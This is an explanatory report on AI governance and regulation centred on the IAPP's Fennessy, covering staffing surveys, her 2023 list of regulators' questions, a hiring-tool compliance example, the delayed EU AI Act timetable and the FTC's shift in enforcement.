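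ISACA's results also cast doubt on some of the IAPP's advice. In its 2025 report, the IAPP recommends drawing on staff from IT, privacy, compliance, ethics and legal departments, and expects that getting them up to speed on AI "will be relatively easy". In ISACA's survey, 53% of respondents believed that today's privacy professionals had skills gaps, most commonly in technical expertise. On the other hand, 55% said that at least half of their privacy staff had started out in a completely different field, so many privacy professionals could presumably change fields again.

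ISACA sells its own products, now including an AI governance credential, according to Maundrill (2026) in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*. Its survey also drew on its own community. However, ISACA would have little commercial reason to invent its finding about team size, since shrinking departments with falling budgets are poor customers.

### Eight kinds of work

Some privacy professionals would rather not have all of this work. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an opinion piece published by the IAPP, Troester-Falk writes that many are being asked to help lead AI governance before their employers have decided which part of it belongs to privacy. She finds some of the work familiar, such as risk assessment, vendor oversight and documentation, and proposes sorting the tasks into those to keep, learn, redirect and buy.

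On 30 September 2026, the IAPP published a classification of AI governance jobs. Casovan introduces it in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, where she says that no single role describes an AI governance professional. The IAPP studied its surveys from 2023 to 2026, research by other organisations, and public job profiles collected between January and July 2026 that explicitly called for AI governance work. It then divided the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance (checking that a system does what its makers claim).

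Privacy is not one of the eight. A privacy lawyer could fit under legal or risk, and someone who has run privacy assessments might do well in governance or assurance. Technical and product work would be much further from what most privacy professionals do. The framework therefore fits rather well with the 2025 table, in which half a dozen departments share AI governance, but badly with the idea of one profession turning into another.

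However, the method probably understates the role of privacy staff. Public job profiles show the positions that employers define openly, many of which are likely to be new. They would miss a privacy manager who takes on AI reviews without a change of title. The IAPP also used surveys, which can identify such people, and Casovan notes that the surveys helped show whether AI tasks were going to existing positions or new ones.

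The IAPP will use the framework as a baseline for its research and training. Casovan hopes to match the roles to an outside standard, such as the EU's digital skills framework, but thinks the job market has to mature first.

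## Fennessy's own comments on AI regulation

Most of the IAPP's commentary on AI law comes from Fennessy's colleagues. Her longest statement on the subject is *Regulators' rulebook for AI: Bit by bit*, an article the IAPP (2023) published in August 2023. In it, she advises companies on what regulators were likely to ask them about AI and takes no position on whether any new law should pass.

### The case for preparing early

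Fennessy starts by describing how little AI law there was. China had interim rules on generative AI, which took effect that month. Canada's AI and Data Act, part of the larger Bill C-27, left most practical details to later regulations. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and she expected companies to get about two years before most of their duties applied. The United States had a voluntary risk framework and a White House "blueprint" of principles, but regulators couldn't enforce either.

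In the meantime, companies were still bound by older laws, which regulators were already applying to AI. Fennessy quotes Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who told an IAPP conference that April that "generative AI is regulated" and that unpredictability is rarely a defence. LaCasse (2023) reports in *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices* that Bedoya also pointed to US laws against discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, none of which exempts AI.

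Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had gone further in spring 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT. It alleged that OpenAI didn't check users' ages and had no legal basis for collecting the large amount of personal data it used for training. The Garante didn't need an AI law to impose the ban. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after making changes.

Fennessy then treats the regulators' questions as clues to what they expect. For instance, they were asking when a company had decided not to release a product after assessing its risks, from which a company can infer that it should have a procedure that can stop a release. The inference is sensible but not certain, since an investigator may ask about things that no law requires. Fennessy concedes that courts had not yet tested much of this thinking, and that some of the questions had no clear or even feasible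 answer.

Finally, Fennessy expected companies to put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI before the new laws arrived, and argued that rebuilding a system under an enforcement action would cost far more than designing it with regulators' questions in mind. The FTC had already taken such action in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures.

But she gives no figures, and her comparison ignores how likely enforcement is. If rebuilding costs ten times as much as early preparation but only one company in twenty ever has to do it, waiting is cheaper on average. Her argument is therefore strongest for big developers and for companies in closely watched fields such as lending and hiring. A company may also have other reasons to prepare, such as wanting to treat applicants fairly.

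### What regulators were asking

The IAPP article contains 57 questions in seven groups. The totals below come from counting them, and the examples are paraphrases.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 10 | Who decides that a product is safe enough to release? |
| Transparency and explainability | 4 | Have you tested whether people understand what you tell them about the system? |
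| Sourcing data | 8 | Which websites did you scrape for training data? |
| Data protection | 17 | How do you keep personal data out of the training set? |
| Individual requests | 6 | How can people correct or erase their data? |
| Automated decisions, discrimination and civil rights | 6 | Does the system disadvantage people of a particular race or sex? |
| Third parties | 6 | What do you require of other companies that build on your product? |

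Data protection has by far the most questions, probably because privacy regulators were among the first to investigate AI products. It also has the hardest question, how a developer limits its use of personal data to what is necessary. Fennessy calls this largely unresolved in a field where people regard ever larger data sets as the way forward.

Some regulators had already moved from asking questions to making demands. The Garante wanted OpenAI to run a publicity campaign on radio, television, in newspapers and online to inform people about the use of their data for training. It also wanted the service to exclude children under 13, and older teenagers who lacked parental consent. Singapore's regulator recommended that companies publicly describe the quality of their training data.

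The group on automated decisions has the firmest legal basis. The GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators had been enforcing it for years. US civil rights law also predates current AI systems.

None of the 57 items on the list specifically covers models that could help someone build a weapon or cause mass casualties, the kind of risk that California's frontier-model law later addressed. The list reflects what privacy, consumer and civil rights agencies cared about in 2023, and it would be a poor guide to the newer laws on the most powerful models.

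Fennessy notes that the FTC asked many questions about staff, and comments that without professionals to implement them, "policies are meaningless". The IAPP takes the same position, and the article ends by recommending the IAPP's list of what AI governance professionals should know. The point about staff is still fair, because a company can hardly say who approved a risk if nobody was responsible for approving it.

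### A company with a bought-in hiring tool

Fennessy warns that regulators will look at companies that use or modify other people's AI as well as at those that develop it. For example, they could look at a retailer that buys software to score job applicants and automatically reject those with low scores, even if the retailer didn't build the software and may know little about how it works.

The retailer would first have to determine its legal role. Under EU law, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles data on another's behalf is a processor. The retailer chose to screen applicants, so it is most likely a controller, with the vendor as its processor. It would need a legal basis for using the applications, a limit on how long it keeps them, and probably a data protection impact assessment.

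The automatic rejections are the biggest problem in Germany. The retailer would have to find out whether one of the GDPR's exceptions applies or put a person in charge of the decisions, and be ready to explain the scoring to applicants. In Ohio, it would need to check the results for discrimination. If the tool passed 30% of men and 18% of women, the retailer should know this before a regulator does, and should be able to show that the scoring criteria matter for the job. It would also have to offer a fair alternative to disabled applicants whom the test might score inaccurately. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had included discrimination by AI in its enforcement plan for that year.

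Fennessy's list is less helpful for the purchase. Nearly all of her third-party questions are for the developer, about how its customers use the product. The retailer has to reverse them and ask the vendor what it tested, on which groups of people, and whether it will announce changes to the model. The retailer can't answer questions about training data on its own, so it should get the vendor's answers written into the contract before it pays.

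### The EU AI Act's timetable

Fennessy wrote that EU negotiators could finish by the end of 2023, and they did so on 9 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, so her estimate of two years was right for the law as first passed.

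The EU then changed the dates. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new dates.

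| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on harmful uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
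| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Companies with stand-alone high-risk systems now have three years and four months from the act's entry into force to comply, instead of two years. The European Parliament and Council of the EU blame late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, had accepted the case for a delay a year earlier. But Duball (2025) reports in *Navigate 2025* that he warned a long delay could deprive the law of the momentum it needs.

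The law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that the delay doesn't cover the transparency duties, which still began in August 2026. The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty, which was already in force. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

This weakens Fennessy's argument about cost, at least for the AI Act. A company that hurried to be ready for August 2026 spent the money more than a year before it had to. The act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The retailer's vendor could therefore sell the same hiring tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, if it made no significant changes to the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

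The delay supports her argument about existing law. Until December 2027, a German regulator that objects to the hiring tool will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law, the situation Fennessy described in 2023.

Canada has waited even longer. Its bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the government never issued the regulations that were to fill in the details. Companies that followed Fennessy's advice to prepare for the questions regulators were already asking would have lost less than those that prepared for the bill.

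### The FTC changes course

Among American agencies, Fennessy relied most on the FTC. The agency can act against deception, as when a company breaks a promise about data, and against unfairness, which can cover harmful conduct even where the company promised nothing. In a podcast interview published on 9 March 2023 by the privacy consultancy Red Clover Advisors (2023), she said the FTC's cases were shifting from deception towards unfairness, which she called a higher bar and more subjective.

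The FTC has since moved at least partway back. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said at the IAPP's 2025 conference that the agency should "avoid stretching" its legal authority and would not "hammer" AI with misguided enforcement or excessive regulation, according to White (2025) in *At GPS 2025*. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency would go case by case and would not set general rules in advance. Duball, who reported Meador's remarks, adds that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned companies' false claims about their use of AI, and that the agency reopened and set aside an earlier action against Rytr.

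Existing law still applies to AI in the United States, as Fennessy wrote. But a regulator's questions are evidence of what its current leaders want, and those leaders can change faster than a company can redesign its products. An American company that built its programme around the FTC's 2023 questions probably prepared for some questions the agency is now less likely to ask. Programmes based on civil rights statutes or the GDPR should have lasted better.

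People who want more AI law and people who want less can both accept Fennessy's claim that existing law covers AI, so the claim is not evidence of a political position. Bedoya made the same point to warn companies. Duball reports that Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made it in 2025 when he complained of the common perception that AI is largely unregulated.

### The podcast on privacy law

Fennessy's most candid comments on legislation are about privacy, not AI. In the Red Clover Advisors interview, she said it "continues to shock me" that the United States was almost the only major democracy without a federal privacy law. This is about as close as she comes to giving a personal view on what Congress should do, and it is fairly mild for someone whose employer is policy neutral.

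Fennessy thought Congress had come closer to passing a federal privacy law in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, than at any time in 20 years. Five state privacy laws were about to take effect, businesses wanted one national standard, and privacy advocates supported the bill. Republicans and Democrats had also found a compromise on the two hardest questions, whether individuals could sue companies and how far the federal law would preempt state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, withheld her support over enforcement and preemption.

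For 2023, Fennessy expected many more state laws before any federal one, and thought a children's privacy bill was more likely to pass first than a general one. Neither passed in that Congress. But she thought that if a state let individuals sue under its privacy law, Congress would move quickly to preempt it. She did not say whether preemption would be a good thing.

The interview also touched on AI, which was in the news because of strange conversations between users and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Fennessy mentioned these conversations and said everyone needed to think about AI very quickly. She was still generous to the companies behind the big launches, saying they had clearly given AI a lot of thought and put important guardrails in place. She also said privacy professionals were at the forefront of AI governance because their employers were asking them to do the work. This is the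 closest she has come on record to making the IAPP's claim about them herself.

Fennessy argued that the size of a privacy fine mattered less than whether the regulator made the company change its business, citing the European decisions against Meta in January 2023. She applied much the same idea to AI in the later article, when she warned about rebuilding algorithms.

### Panels and missing positions

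Fennessy has also moderated discussions on AI policy, where her job was to draw out other people's views. At her panel on American and European approaches in April 2023, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said he hoped it would restrain high-risk systems without stifling development. Alexander Macgillivray of the White House said much the same about future American rules. LaCasse's report on the panel doesn't include any opinion from Fennessy.

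Her IAPP profile lists her as moderator of a November 2024 panel on what to expect from the new US administration, and as a speaker in a conversation with Holyoak at the 2025 conference. No recording or report of what she said at either appears to be public. Holyoak's published speech from that conference, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* (2025), is a separate keynote.

The conversation with Meador is better documented. The agenda, IAPP's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Mark R. Meador on Priorities for 2026* (2026), promised advice on where organisations should focus "to avoid an FTC call". According to Duball, Fennessy asked whether the FTC might set more prescriptive security standards, and how its power to act against deception would work when AI-generated content is widespread. Her members would want answers to these questions, but the questions don't show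 which answers she hoped for.

No known statement by Fennessy addresses whether the EU AI Act is a good law, whether the EU was right to delay it, what federal AI policy the United States should adopt, or whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. Her comments on preemption in the podcast predate the dispute over state AI laws and concern privacy law, which involved a different bill and a different compromise.
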